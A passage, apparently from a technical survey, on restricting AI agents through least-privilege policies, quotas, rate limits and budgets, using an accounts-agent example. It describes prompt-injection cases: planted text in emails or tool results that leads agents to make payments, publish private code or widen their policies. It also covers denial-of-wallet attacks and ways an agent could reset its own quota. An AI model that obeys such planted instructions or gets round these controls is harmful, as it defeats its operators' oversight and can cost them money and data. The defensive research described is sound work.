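A vague request can lead a model to set a wide policy. "Sort out the Harlow Paper invoice" could mean entering it, paying it or disputing it, and a model that prioritizes completing the task will probably allow all three.

AuthBench, from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests this skill. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, the benchmark asks models to generate the least-privilege set of permissions under a fixed instruction to respect least privilege. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports that, in a study on the same question, frontier models left out permissions that the work required and granted others that were sensitive or that the work never used. Telling a model to be stricter therefore won't solve the problem, because it might remove some unnecessary permissions but would also cause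 more false denials.

A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that a policy is narrow. Suppose the accounts agent's policy forbids payments but lets `post_entry` write to any account in the ledger. If every attack in a benchmark attempts a payment, the defence will score perfectly, but an attacker could still falsify the accounts. Ajar, a 2026 benchmark from Sharma and colleagues, instead measures how much privilege a defence leaves open. This is closer to what least functionality requires, because it includes actions that no attacker has tried yet.

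An attacker may also try to influence the policy. The usual defense is to derive the policy only from trusted input. Progent's first policy meets this condition because the model writes it before any tool has returned data. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents with a system called CapScope, which sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. If the agent later delegates work to other agents, they can receive only authority within that limit.

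The user's request may not be fully trustworthy, though. Shi and colleagues assume the request is harmless. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's intentions but not everything in the prompt, because people paste in text from other sources. If the clerk copies a supplier's email into her request, any instruction hidden in the email reaches the model that writes the policy before the first tool call. A harness could reduce this risk by marking pasted text and withholding it from that model, but then the policy might miss something the task needs.

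The second reply is to let the policy shrink automatically but require approval before it grows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because harmful text in a tool result may cause a policy update to loosen the restrictions. It also describes handwritten policies as error-prone. The solver answers the first objection as long as someone refuses the bad expansions. Refusing all expansions is safest, but the agent in the Slack example would then find Alice's email and be unable to do what the email asked.

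A third protection is an outer limit that no policy for a single task can override. Progent lets an organization write general rules, which the software checks first. If a rule forbids payments above €10,000, a model can't permit one, however it interprets the request. Noyan similarly combines a classifier that identifies the current task with a maximum set of tools for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. These limits rarely change, so an organization can reasonably expect a security specialist to write them.

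The simplest solution for the accounts department is probably to avoid generated policies. It has a few tasks that recur every day, so an administrator can write one policy for each and let the clerk choose the task from a menu. Generated policies are more useful for a general assistant, whose users may ask for something new each time. Even there, the model should only be able to narrow a limit that a person has set.

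### Elastic least privilege

All these methods restrict what the agent can do, but they generally give the model no information about how much authority each option would use. Parkinson and colleagues' October 2026 proposal for elastic least privilege would make this information part of the agent's planning. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can obtain more for a limited time, within a range its owner has set. The additional permissions use up units of a budget for as long as the agent holds them. The agent can see how many units they use and return permissions early to save units.

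The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum covers every additional permission the agent holds. The weight *w* reflects what a permission can change, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties. The main one is untrusted input together with sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of these three properties, *s* is 1.5. With two, it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. Returning a permission doesn't remove its property from the session, because the model's context still contains whatever the agent has read.

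Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to repair a public code project. It already has one of the properties because it has read comments from strangers. Read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public project adds a second property. An agent that requested both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If it read for six minutes, then added write access for six more and returned both permissions, it would use 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request.

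In a second scenario, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private projects, each for between 11 and 18 minutes, before it uses up its budget of 600 units. The system refuses to let it publish anything. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the forbidden combination, not the budget, prevents the leak here. A leak can take seconds, so they recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Both scenarios come from a simulation whose values they chose to illustrate the design, so the numbers aren't evidence that it works.

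Systems that charge people for risky access go back at least to a 2004 proposal for the US intelligence community. A recurring worry was the burden of all the extra decisions. An agent can compare costs at every step without getting tired of it, which is the best argument for trying the idea again. However, people were supposed to save their budget because they feared an audit, and an agent has no such reason. The system therefore has to enforce the budget. That enforcement alone limits how much additional authority the agent can hold over time:

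total weight × time ≤ starting budget + units refilled + units the owner adds

This limit holds even if the model ignores the costs. Showing them to the model is worthwhile only if the model then chooses less powerful tools or returns permissions sooner.

The complete system is untested, and Parkinson and colleagues call its practical performance an open question. They propose comparing four conditions: no information, an instruction to prefer least privilege, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. Their experiment with privilege labels, which they ran with Vallati, covers the first three. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of high-privilege tools, but labels and an instruction together raised the share of tasks completed without those tools from 18.8% to 51.1% on Qwen3.5-397B.

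These results suggest that visible costs would need to come with a clear instruction. They don't show whether an enforced budget would help further, or whether agents would return permissions early, because the labels were fixed numbers and the agents had nothing to return. Visible costs could reveal to an attacker which resources are sensitive, so Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving only rough categories. In their small test with two Qwen models, labels of low, medium and high reduced over-reach at least as much as exact costs did.

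The design would also obstruct some legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need a special exception, since the agent can't both read the private code and write to the public project after it has seen untrusted text. An attacker could also make the agent use up its budget. The agent would then lose its additional permissions and might have to stop work until the budget refilled or its owner added more.

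## How a quota on tool calls works

A closed tool set restricts which tools the accounts agent can call, but not how often. If the clerk has 30 invoices, the task requires 30 calls to `post_entry`. If the agent can make 3,000, the ability to make the other 2,970 is surplus, like a tool the agent never needs.

A quota on tool calls is a form of least functionality because it reduces how much the agent can do with its permitted tools. The sample policy allows entries of up to €10,000 each. Without a quota, the agent could post an unlimited total, but with a quota of 30 calls, the total can't exceed €300,000.

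### Quotas, rate limits and budgets

A quota caps the total number of tool calls in a run, a task or a period. A rate limit caps the number of calls per unit of time, but not the total. For example, an agent limited to 10 calls a minute can still make 14,400 calls a day. A budget caps another resource, such as tokens or money.

A rate limit keeps an agent from overloading the accounting server and gives people time to step in. At 10 calls a minute, an agent stuck in a loop needs 50 minutes to post 500 duplicate entries. A quota of 30 calls would stop it after 30 entries, but all 30 could go through within seconds, so a company may well want both limits.

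The harness should also respond differently to a rate limit and a quota. Anthropic's *web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, lists the error `too_many_requests` for an exceeded rate limit and `max_uses_exceeded` for an exhausted quota. The harness can wait and try again after a `too_many_requests` error, but waiting doesn't help after `max_uses_exceeded`.

A quota that resets at fixed intervals acts as a slow rate limit over longer periods. A quota of 30 calls a day, for example, permits 10,950 calls a year. For a task with a definite end, such as entering one batch of invoices, it is safer to set one quota for the whole task.

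Budgets are harder to enforce than quotas because nobody knows exactly how many tokens a model's answer will use until it is complete. A tool call always uses one unit of a quota, but the quota doesn't limit how many tokens each step uses. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents overspent, describes a single model call that used up to 2 million tokens.

### What a quota has to specify

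"At most 30 calls" is too vague for software to apply. A full specification for the accounts agent might look like this:

```
task: enter_invoices
quota:
  tool: accounting/post_entry
  cap: 30
  counts: every attempt sent to the accounting server
  period: one batch of invoices
  shared_by: the agent and all its sub-agents
  reset_by: the clerk, by starting a new batch
  at_limit: refuse, and tell the clerk which invoices remain
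```

This quota counts attempts because an agent could otherwise repeat a failing call forever. Whether a call succeeded is also not always clear, since the server may post an entry and then lose the connection before confirming it. But failed calls then use up the quota. If one call in ten fails, 30 attempts produce only 27 entries, and the clerk has to deal with the other three invoices.

A quota may fail to count some retries. In one of Khan's tests, the model Llama 3.3 often produced malformed tool calls in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. CrewAI used up its internal retries before its iteration limit took effect, and none of the ten runs finished.

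A quota can apply to one tool or to all of them together. An overall quota of 90 would let the agent read 30 invoices, look up 30 suppliers and post 30 entries, but the agent could also use all 90 calls on `post_entry`. Tools that change something should therefore have their own quotas, with an overall quota to stop loops among the other tools. If `post_entry` accepted a list of entries, a single call could post 3,000 of them, so the policy would also have to limit the length of the list.

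The period a quota covers matters as much as the number of calls it allows. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, lets developers limit the tool calls in a run or in a thread. A run is one invocation of the agent, and a thread can include many runs. A cap of 30 per run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a clerk who starts 20 of them can have 600 entries posted. A cap per user or per day would cover all 20 runs.

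The agent must not be able to reset its own quota, directly or indirectly. According to LangChain's JavaScript reference page, *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, the run count includes the tool calls made since the last human message. If a harness inserted "continue" as a human message whenever the agent stopped, each insertion would reset the count to zero.

When an agent reaches the limit, the software can refuse further calls, stop the run or ask a person. By default, LangChain blocks the excess calls with an error message and lets the model continue with its other tools. This suits the accounts agent, which can still report the invoices it hasn't entered. However, the model can keep attempting refused calls, and each attempt uses tokens. Stopping the run prevents this but may leave work half finished. Asking a person would let a clerk with 31 invoices raise the limit by one, but someone has to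 be there to answer.

Products don't always respond well when an agent reaches its limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's software kit for agents on what happens when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

### Parallel calls and reservations

A model can output several tool calls at once, and the harness may run them in parallel. Suppose the cap is 10, the agent has used 9 calls, and the model outputs four more. The gateway checks the count before each one, finds 9, and concludes that there is room for another call. If all four checks happen before any of the calls adds to the count, all four calls run and the total reaches 13. With *n* parallel calls, the total can reach

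cap − 1 + *n*

Programmers call this a race. Each check gives the right answer at that moment, but other calls can pass the same check before the count changes. The gateway can prevent this by reserving a unit before it runs the call:

```
before a call, in one indivisible step:
  if used + reserved + 1 > cap: refuse
  otherwise: add 1 to reserved

after a call, in one indivisible step:
  subtract 1 from reserved
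  if the call may have started: add 1 to used
```

A lock usually makes the steps indivisible by holding every other call until the current one has finished with the count. The table shows what then happens to the four calls.

| Event | Used | Reserved | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Call A requests a unit | 9 | 1 | The gateway runs the call |
| Calls B, C and D request units | 9 | 1 | The gateway refuses all three |
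| Call A finishes | 10 | 0 | No units remain |

Khan reproduced the race with a spending budget. Three sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, shared a budget of 0.060 cents. Each sent one request to Claude Haiku 4.5. The software estimated that each request would cost 0.031 cents, but the actual cost was 0.023 cents.

When each sub-agent only checked the budget first, all three went ahead and spent 0.069 cents in all 30 trials. When the software used a lock and reserved the estimated cost before each request, the total never exceeded the budget in 30 trials. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers every time, so the trials show how the race works but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

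The locked version was also somewhat wasteful. It ran only one request per trial because two estimates came to 0.062 cents, although two actual requests would have cost only 0.046 cents. A quota on calls doesn't have this problem, because each call uses exactly one unit and the gateway never has to reserve more than that.

### Reservation and settlement in Agent libOS

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies reservation to agents that run for long periods and may crash partway through a call. The software, a prototype from Tsinghua University, runs each agent as a process, much as an operating system runs a program. It keeps counts of tool calls, model calls, bytes read and written, processor time and other resources. A tool call that acts on something outside the software goes through four steps:

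1. **Preflight check.** The software rejects a call that can't fit within the remaining allowance. This check holds nothing back for the call, so several parallel calls can still pass it together.
2. **Reservation.** The software checks the agent's permissions, reserves the most the call could use and records what the agent is about to do. It saves all of this in a single database transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all.
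3. **Dispatch.** The software checks the permissions again and runs the tool.
4. **Settlement.** The software records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome, and replaces the reserved amount with the amount the call used.

If the tool definitely never started, the software releases the reservation. If the tool may have run, the software counts the full reserved amount against the quota unless it has a better measurement, and it doesn't automatically repeat the call. Suppose the accounting server posts the thirtieth entry but the connection fails before it replies. Returning the unit would let the agent post a thirty-first entry under a cap of 30. Counting the unit as used may wrongly block a later call, but that is easier to correct than an extra entry in the ledger.

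Settlement can't undo a tool call. If the accounting step fails after the tool has run, the entry stays in the ledger, and the software has to reconcile the count when it restarts. The counts can also differ from a provider's bill, because Zhang's software counts several attempts to send the same model request as one call, whereas the provider may count each attempt separately.

Zhang also points out that a budget limits an action but doesn't authorize it. The software runs a call only if the agent's process is active, the agent has permission for that resource, the call is within the limits of the task, the policy or a person approves it, enough of the budget remains, and the call goes through a recognized operation. An accounts agent with 20 unused calls still can't call `schedule_payment` while entering invoices, because no rule permits that tool.

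*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a proposed design for software that manages agents, puts rate limits and quotas in each tool's definition. It places the budget check after the policy and risk checks and before execution. This order is sensible because, if the budget check came first, a planted instruction that made an agent attempt a dozen forbidden payments would use up an overall quota even though none of the payments went through.

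Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no false denials in 33 test tasks. The tasks followed fixed plans and tested the whole system, so they provide little evidence about its budgets.

### Quotas for sub-agents

Suppose the accounts agent has a quota of 10 calls and divides a batch of invoices among five sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets its own quota of 10, together they can make 50 calls. If they can start sub-agents of their own, the total has no fixed limit.

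The company could divide the quota and give each sub-agent two calls. This keeps the total at 10, but a sub-agent with three invoices would run out while another might have calls left over. In Khan's experiment, dividing the 0.060 cents gave each of the three sub-agents 0.020 cents, less than the estimated cost of one request. No request ran, although the undivided budget would have covered one. With 0.100 cents, each share covered a request, and all three ran.

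Alternatively, all the sub-agents can draw on one shared count. Khan tested this with four sub-agents and a shared budget of 5 cents. Together they spent 4 cents, but the software served requests in order of arrival, so the sub-agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 requests. A sub-agent caught in a loop could therefore use up the whole allowance.

Zhang's software counts each use against the process that makes it and every process above it, up to the one that started the chain. A company could give the accounts agent a quota of 10 and each of its five sub-agents a quota of 4. A call by a sub-agent would use one unit of its own quota and one of the accounts agent's. The five together could make at most 10 calls, and none could make more than 4. If a sub-agent started a helper, the helper's calls would count against its own quota, the sub-agent's and the accounts agent's.

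When an agent is copied from a saved state, the software reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's, so copying doesn't create a new allowance.

### Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan looked for cases of overspending in agent frameworks on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars. Each framework had either a setting for budgets or token limits, or a reported problem that mentioned excessive costs. Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates, from 21 projects and dated 2023 to 2026. Sixty-three are confirmed overruns. The other 47 are missing features that maintainers acknowledged, requests for such features, and borderline cases.

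The losses were mostly irritating rather than disastrous, but they could add up quickly. One Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, also for a single user.

The table groups all 110 cases by cause, not just the 63 confirmed overruns.

| Cause | Cases | Frameworks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the operator couldn't see properly | 22 | 9 |
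| A growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

These causes are only a rough guide. A second person classified the cases independently, and the two classifiers agreed well on whether a case was an overrun, a feature request or another type (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less on the cause (kappa of 0.44).

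A quota on tool calls would be most relevant to retry loops and delegation, which account for 38 of the 110 cases, though some loops repeat model requests instead of tool calls. It would do little about a context or an image that makes each request more expensive; a budget is better suited to limiting those costs. In one case, a single image overflowed the context 31-fold.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects that had them. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords, 12 had relevant reports, but only one person classified those. Khan also found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is limited evidence against the frameworks, because people rarely report a problem that never occurred.

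### Overshoot in existing frameworks

Khan also measured how far several frameworks exceeded a budget of 0.54 cents when an agent kept retrying a task. LangGraph (from LangChain's developers), CrewAI and AutoGen have built-in limits on steps, iterations or turns. Khan added his own cost check to LangGraph and also tested LiteLLM, a proxy that handles requests to models and tracks spending. The added check and LiteLLM both count the cost of a request only after the request has finished, and then block the next one. Khan's own library, written in Rust, reserves an estimated cost before each request.

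The table shows the average amount spent as a percentage of the budget.

| System | What it limits | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | Steps | 118 | 881 | 606 |
| CrewAI | Iterations | 80 | 1,395 | No run finished |
| AutoGen | Turns | 32 | 908 | 172 |
| LangGraph with cost check | Money, after each request | 116 | 168 | 113 |
| LiteLLM | Money, after each request | 105 | 168 | 113 |
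| Khan's library | Money, before each request | 12 | 0 | 34 |

The limits on steps, iterations and turns did badly because they don't measure spending. With Claude, the agents in LangGraph and CrewAI spent about 9 and 14 times the budget, respectively, and finished their work before reaching the limit. Khan included these limits because operators use them to control spending, though they aren't designed for that.

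The systems that check afterwards did much better, and their remaining weakness is smaller than the table suggests. Each exceeded the budget by part of one request, which is a large share of half a cent but would hardly matter with a budget of $5, unless many requests ran in parallel. A late check would be more serious for a quota on `post_entry` or `schedule_payment`, where a single extra call could be a wrong entry or payment. Each call always uses one unit of the quota, so the gateway doesn't need to wait until after the call to check it.

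Khan's library never exceeded the budget, but its result for Claude was zero because it refused every request, so the agent did no work. With a larger budget of 2 cents and Claude Sonnet 4, the library allowed some requests and stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, while the other five systems exceeded it every time. With its default estimates, the library reserves four to six times the actual cost on average, so an operator has to set aside far more money than the agent will spend.

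### Settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain

Several products already have limits that resemble a quota. They differ in what they count and for how long.

| Setting | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: `max_tool_calls` | Tool calls, probably only to built-in tools | One response |
| Anthropic: `max_uses` | Web searches | One turn |
| LangChain: `ToolCallLimitMiddleware` | Calls to one tool or to all tools | A run or a thread |
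| LangChain: `ModelCallLimitMiddleware` | Model calls | A run or a thread |

According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a model can use built-in tools such as web search or call the developer's own code. Llama Stack, an open-source project with an OpenAI-compatible interface, describes the `max_tool_calls` setting in *Implement the 'max_tool_calls' parameter for the Responses API* as a cap on the total calls to built-in tools in one response. If OpenAI counts the same way, calls to a company's own `post_entry` function don't count toward the cap, and the company's harness has to count them.

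Llama Stack's version also counts calls to MCP tools. It rejects any value below 1, and its developers found that OpenAI's interface did the same. A developer who wants no tool calls therefore has to leave the tools out, which is the right way to close a tool set anyway.

The OpenAI setting may not always have worked. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports setting the limit to 5 for a research model and often seeing more than 100 completed web searches. This is one person's report about older models, and it could reflect a mistake or a fault that OpenAI has since fixed. An operator can easily check for such a fault by setting a cap of 2, giving the agent a task that needs five searches and reading the log.

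Anthropic's `max_uses` caps the number of web searches, including failed ones. When a turn spans several requests, Anthropic also counts the searches from earlier requests, except those Claude ran from a program it wrote to filter the results. In recent versions of the tool, Claude searches from code by default, so a long turn could include more searches than the cap appears to allow. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, web search is on by default and `max_uses` isn't available. Both choices are the opposite of least functionality, although a search can do less direct damage than a payment.

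Of the four settings, LangChain's tool-call limit comes closest to a full quota. A developer can cap `post_entry` separately and choose whether the agent continues, raises an error or stops at the limit. If the agent stops while several parallel calls are waiting, LangChain skips the remaining calls and sends the model the reason.

LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls rather than tool calls. Each model call can produce several tool calls, so 10 model calls with four tool calls each make 40. LangGraph's step limit is even further from a count of tool calls. In Khan's tests, a limit of 16 allowed at most eight steps by the agent.

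A cap on model calls is still useful alongside a quota. If the accounts agent has used its 30 entries and keeps trying to post a thirty-first, every attempt fails, but the company still pays for the model call behind each one. LangChain checks the number of model calls before sending each request, so it can stop the agent before the company pays for another attempt.

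## What quotas prevent, and how to set them

On payment day the accounts agent needs `schedule_payment`, so a closed tool set can't prevent a wrong payment. A quota can still limit how much money the agent could lose if the size of each payment is also limited.

### The bound on losses

Suppose the gateway runs at most *nᵢ* calls to tool *i*, and one call to that tool can cause a loss of at most *Lᵢ*. All the calls to tool *i* together can then cause a loss of at most *nᵢ* × *Lᵢ*. Adding this up over every tool the agent can call gives

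total loss ≤ Σ (*nᵢ* × *Lᵢ*)

If the company allows three payments a day and the gateway refuses any payment above €5,000, the agent can lose at most €15,000 a day through payments. The agent also reads invoices and checks approvals, but those calls cost a few cents each and hardly change the total. This limit holds whether the cause is a planted instruction, a misread invoice or a loop.

Different pairs of limits can give the same bound. Fifteen payments of at most €1,000 also add up to €15,000. This pair suits a company with many small invoices better, because it covers more of the ordinary work and a single wrong payment costs less.

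The bound holds only if the gateway counts calls correctly. To handle parallel calls and sub-agents, the gateway must reserve quota before each call runs and keep one count shared by the agent and its sub-agents. The worst loss per call depends on the agent's other tools, because one email can do far more harm if the agent can read the payroll.

### When one call does all the damage

The bound helps little if a single call can do enormous harm. With a quota of one, the agent could still delete the whole ledger with `run_query`, email 10,000 people at once, or retrieve every supplier record. The formula still holds, but *Lᵢ* is so large that even the smallest quota permits an unacceptable loss.

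The company should then cap the effect instead of the number of calls. The table gives an example for each kind of effect.

| Effect | Possible cap | What the gateway has to count |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | €12,000 a day | The sum of all payments, including those in progress |
| Rows changed or deleted | 5 per task | Rows affected by each database command |
| Rows disclosed | 50 per task | Rows in each result |
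| People contacted | 20 a day | Everyone who would receive each message |

A cap on the day's total also prevents the agent from getting around the limit on each payment by splitting a large payment into small ones. Suppose the agent has paid €9,000 of its €12,000 daily cap and tries to pay another €4,000. The payment is within the €5,000 limit, but the gateway refuses it because the total would be €13,000.

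Effects are harder to count than calls. The gateway can check the amount of a payment in advance because it is in the tool call, but the call usually doesn't show how many rows a query will return. The gateway can have the database stop at the limit, or count the rows in the result and withhold it from the model if there are too many. A deletion has to be checked before it becomes permanent. The tool has to run the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo until the tool confirms them, and cancel it if it affects more than five rows. Recipients are also hard to count, because one address can belong to a mailing list with thousands of members.

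A cap on calls is enough when each call has about the same small effect, as with `post_entry`. It stops loops and is simpler to enforce than a cap on effects. When the effect depends on the arguments, the company should cap the effect and perhaps the calls as well. If even one instance would be unacceptable, as with deleting the ledger, a cap is not enough, and the company should remove the ability from the tool set or require approval each time.

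A quota on effects counts harmful and harmless ones alike. An agent limited to one recipient could still send a confidential file to a competitor. To prevent that, the company needs a list of permitted recipients.

### How costs run away

Even a tool that can't change anything costs money to use, and the cost of a run grows faster than the number of calls, because the model processes the whole context again at every step. If the context starts with *P* tokens and each result adds *T* tokens, then *N* model calls process

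*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

input tokens in total. With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, 10 model calls process 65,000 tokens, 20 process 230,000, and 100 process 5.15 million. Many providers charge less for text they have processed recently, but the saving varies widely.

An attacker can exploit this to run up the victim's bill, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks from a tool server that the company has already allowed. The server returns oversized but plausible results and gives the agent reasons to continue. The attack doesn't require the company's passwords, and the agent may still complete its task.

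They ran 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are no longer recent. They could calculate the cost of 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones. The median attack cost $0.72 and the most expensive $3.40, while no ordinary session cost more than $0.025. These sums are small, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would notice them.

The paper reports one session that processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first request. This ratio makes the attacks look worse than they were, because some sessions began with a request of only a few words. Ordinary sessions also typically processed 24 to 55 times as many input tokens as their first request on five of the six model families.

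### The denial-of-wallet defence

The defence runs in the harness. Before each new model call, it checks the size of the context, how fast the context is growing, the number of tool calls, and the money spent so far. If any of these is over its limit, the harness doesn't make the call. Zhang and colleagues defined three sets of limits.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
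| Context tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Context tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth from one turn to the next, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth compared with the first request | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total tool calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

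The limit on relative growth applies only when the context grows by more than 2,000 tokens, so a short first request doesn't set it off immediately.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each set of limits, and the defence stopped all of them, mostly through the growth check. On six of the attacks, the moderate growth check stopped the session after about 4% of the attack's recorded cost on average. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six, but only after 26%. Removing the caps on tool calls did not make the defence stop these attacks any later.

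The caps on calls mattered more against attacks designed to grow the context slowly. The researchers built seven test sequences, four of them meant to reach the call caps first. Under the moderate limits, the cost never exceeded $0.105. In live tests, the defence stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

The caps on calls caused most of the loss of legitimate work. The moderate growth check wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. But in a test of 60 legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps each, the moderate cap of five consecutive tool turns interrupted every workflow at the sixth turn. That cap would be unusable for any agent that does more than answer short questions.

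The researchers then made the limit on consecutive turns depend on how fast the context is growing. The revised defence still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, and 53 of the 60 workflows finished. The $0.10 cost limit interrupted the other seven.

To address this, they let the budget grow with verified progress. The agent starts with $0.10, and the limit rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it reaches milestones. The harness checks the milestones itself and ignores progress reported by the model or a tool. On 24 workflows with Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 with the growing budget and 13 with a fixed $0.10. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

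This is encouraging, but the test did not include a fixed budget of $0.16, so some or all of the benefit may come from the extra money rather than the milestones. The fixed budget also did better when it ran second (9 of 12 workflows) than when it ran first (4 of 12), perhaps because the provider had already processed some of the text and charged less for it.

A harness can also reduce the cost of each call by summarizing or deleting old tool results. Sessions cost 21% to 36% more when it kept them in full. On tasks that needed the earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases on one provider and 11 of 12 on another, while agents with the results deleted succeeded in only 2 of 12 on each.

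### Bounded Autonomy and its recovery pool

A limit that stops an agent partway through a task can waste everything it has done so far. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a defence that reserves part of the budget for finishing interrupted work. It has four parts:

1. **A fixed plan.** Before the run, trusted software divides the task into subtasks, each with its own permitted tools and a condition for completion. The agent can change its approach within a subtask but can't add new ones. The software checks business records to confirm that a subtask is complete, so the agent can't unlock the next one merely by reporting success.
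2. **One budget per subtask.** Each subtask receives a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it.
3. **A gateway.** All model and tool calls pass through it, and it reserves tokens before each model call.
4. **A recovery pool.** The software sets aside 10% of the run's tokens for subtasks that run out of budget, get stuck in a loop or suffer a temporary failure.

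If the accounts agent gets stuck posting an entry, the software stops it and checks whether the entry is already in the ledger. If it isn't, the agent gets a new context containing only verified facts and tries again with tokens from a pool that all subtasks share. Nothing refills the pool, and a run can have at most three recovery attempts. Without these limits, an attacker could cause failures to get more tokens.

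Separate caps limit the whole run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 100 steps and 2,100 seconds. They mainly control costs and loops. If all 400 tool calls could be payments of €5,000, losses could reach €2 million, so a company would also need a much smaller quota on `schedule_payment`.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in areas such as air travel, retail and banking. The comparison agent had the same plan but none of the new controls. Without attacks, both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%. Token use hardly changed.

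The table gives the results under attack with Qwen3.8-Flash. The first two columns of figures compare the protected agent with the comparison agent at the highest attack intensity. The last two show how many tasks the protected agent completed, averaged over all intensities, with and without the recovery pool.

| Attack | Tokens used | Tasks completed | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
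| Text that accumulates in the context | −22.5% | −14 points | 58% | 21% |
| One oversized tool result | −76.9% | −3 points | 64% | 23% |
| Repeated false errors | −5.1% | +5 points | 55% | 31% |

The defence is very effective against oversized results. It saves much less in the other two cases, and against accumulating text it also considerably reduces the work the agent completes. The recovery pool is clearly worthwhile, because without it strict budgets would have prevented the agent from completing most tasks under attack. An attacker could then have stopped the work even without being able to run up the bill. The agent used less than 40% of the pool on average in each kind of attack.

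The experiment doesn't show whether the caps of 100 and 400 calls helped. Chen and colleagues didn't test them separately, and the attack with false errors caused at most four errors per task, so the agent probably never came near 400 tool calls.

### Choosing the number

For some tasks, the right quota is known in advance. For example, the harness can set the quota for a batch of invoices by counting the files. This is better than a statistical estimate because the quota is never far above what the task needs.

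For tasks of unpredictable length, the company can record how many calls the agent uses in successful runs and set the cap at a high percentile. Suppose the accounts agent answers suppliers' questions about missing payments, and the company has records of 200 successful runs. The company sorts the runs from fewest calls to most and finds the 95th percentile at run number 0.95 × 200 = 190. If that run used 12 calls, the cap would be 12.

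| Cap | Percentile | Successful runs over the cap | Expected false denials per 1,000 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 calls | 50th | 100 | 500 |
| 12 calls | 95th | 10 | 50 |
| 18 calls | 99th | 2 | 10 |
| 41 calls | Maximum | 0 | Unknown |

Raising the cap from 12 to 18 would prevent 40 false denials per 1,000 tasks. If each costs the company €10 of a clerk's time, that saves €0.40 per task on average. In return, an agent that gets out of control could make six more calls. A higher cap is worthwhile if

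share of tasks rescued × cost of a false denial > chance of a runaway × extra loss

If the six extra calls only read records, they might cost €0.30, and the higher cap would save money even if every task ran out of control. If each call could pay out €5,000, the six would add €30,000 to the possible loss, and the higher cap would be worthwhile only if fewer than one task in 75,000 ran out of control. Tools that only read public or harmless data can therefore have generous caps, while payment tools should have tight ones, even though these will cause more false denials.

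Two published experiments based their limits on how much most tasks needed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set a budget of 50 tool calls per run for agents that search the web, because only 0.8% of the questions in one collection needed more. To set token budgets, Chen and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the tokens needed in ordinary tasks, checked how far other tasks exceeded it, raised the budget accordingly, and then added 2%.

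Estimating a high percentile requires many runs. With 20 runs, the 99th percentile is just the longest run, and the next long task may well exceed it. Chen and colleagues had only 23 training tasks for air travel, so their adjustment was the largest excess among those tasks. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to cover a given share of future tasks.

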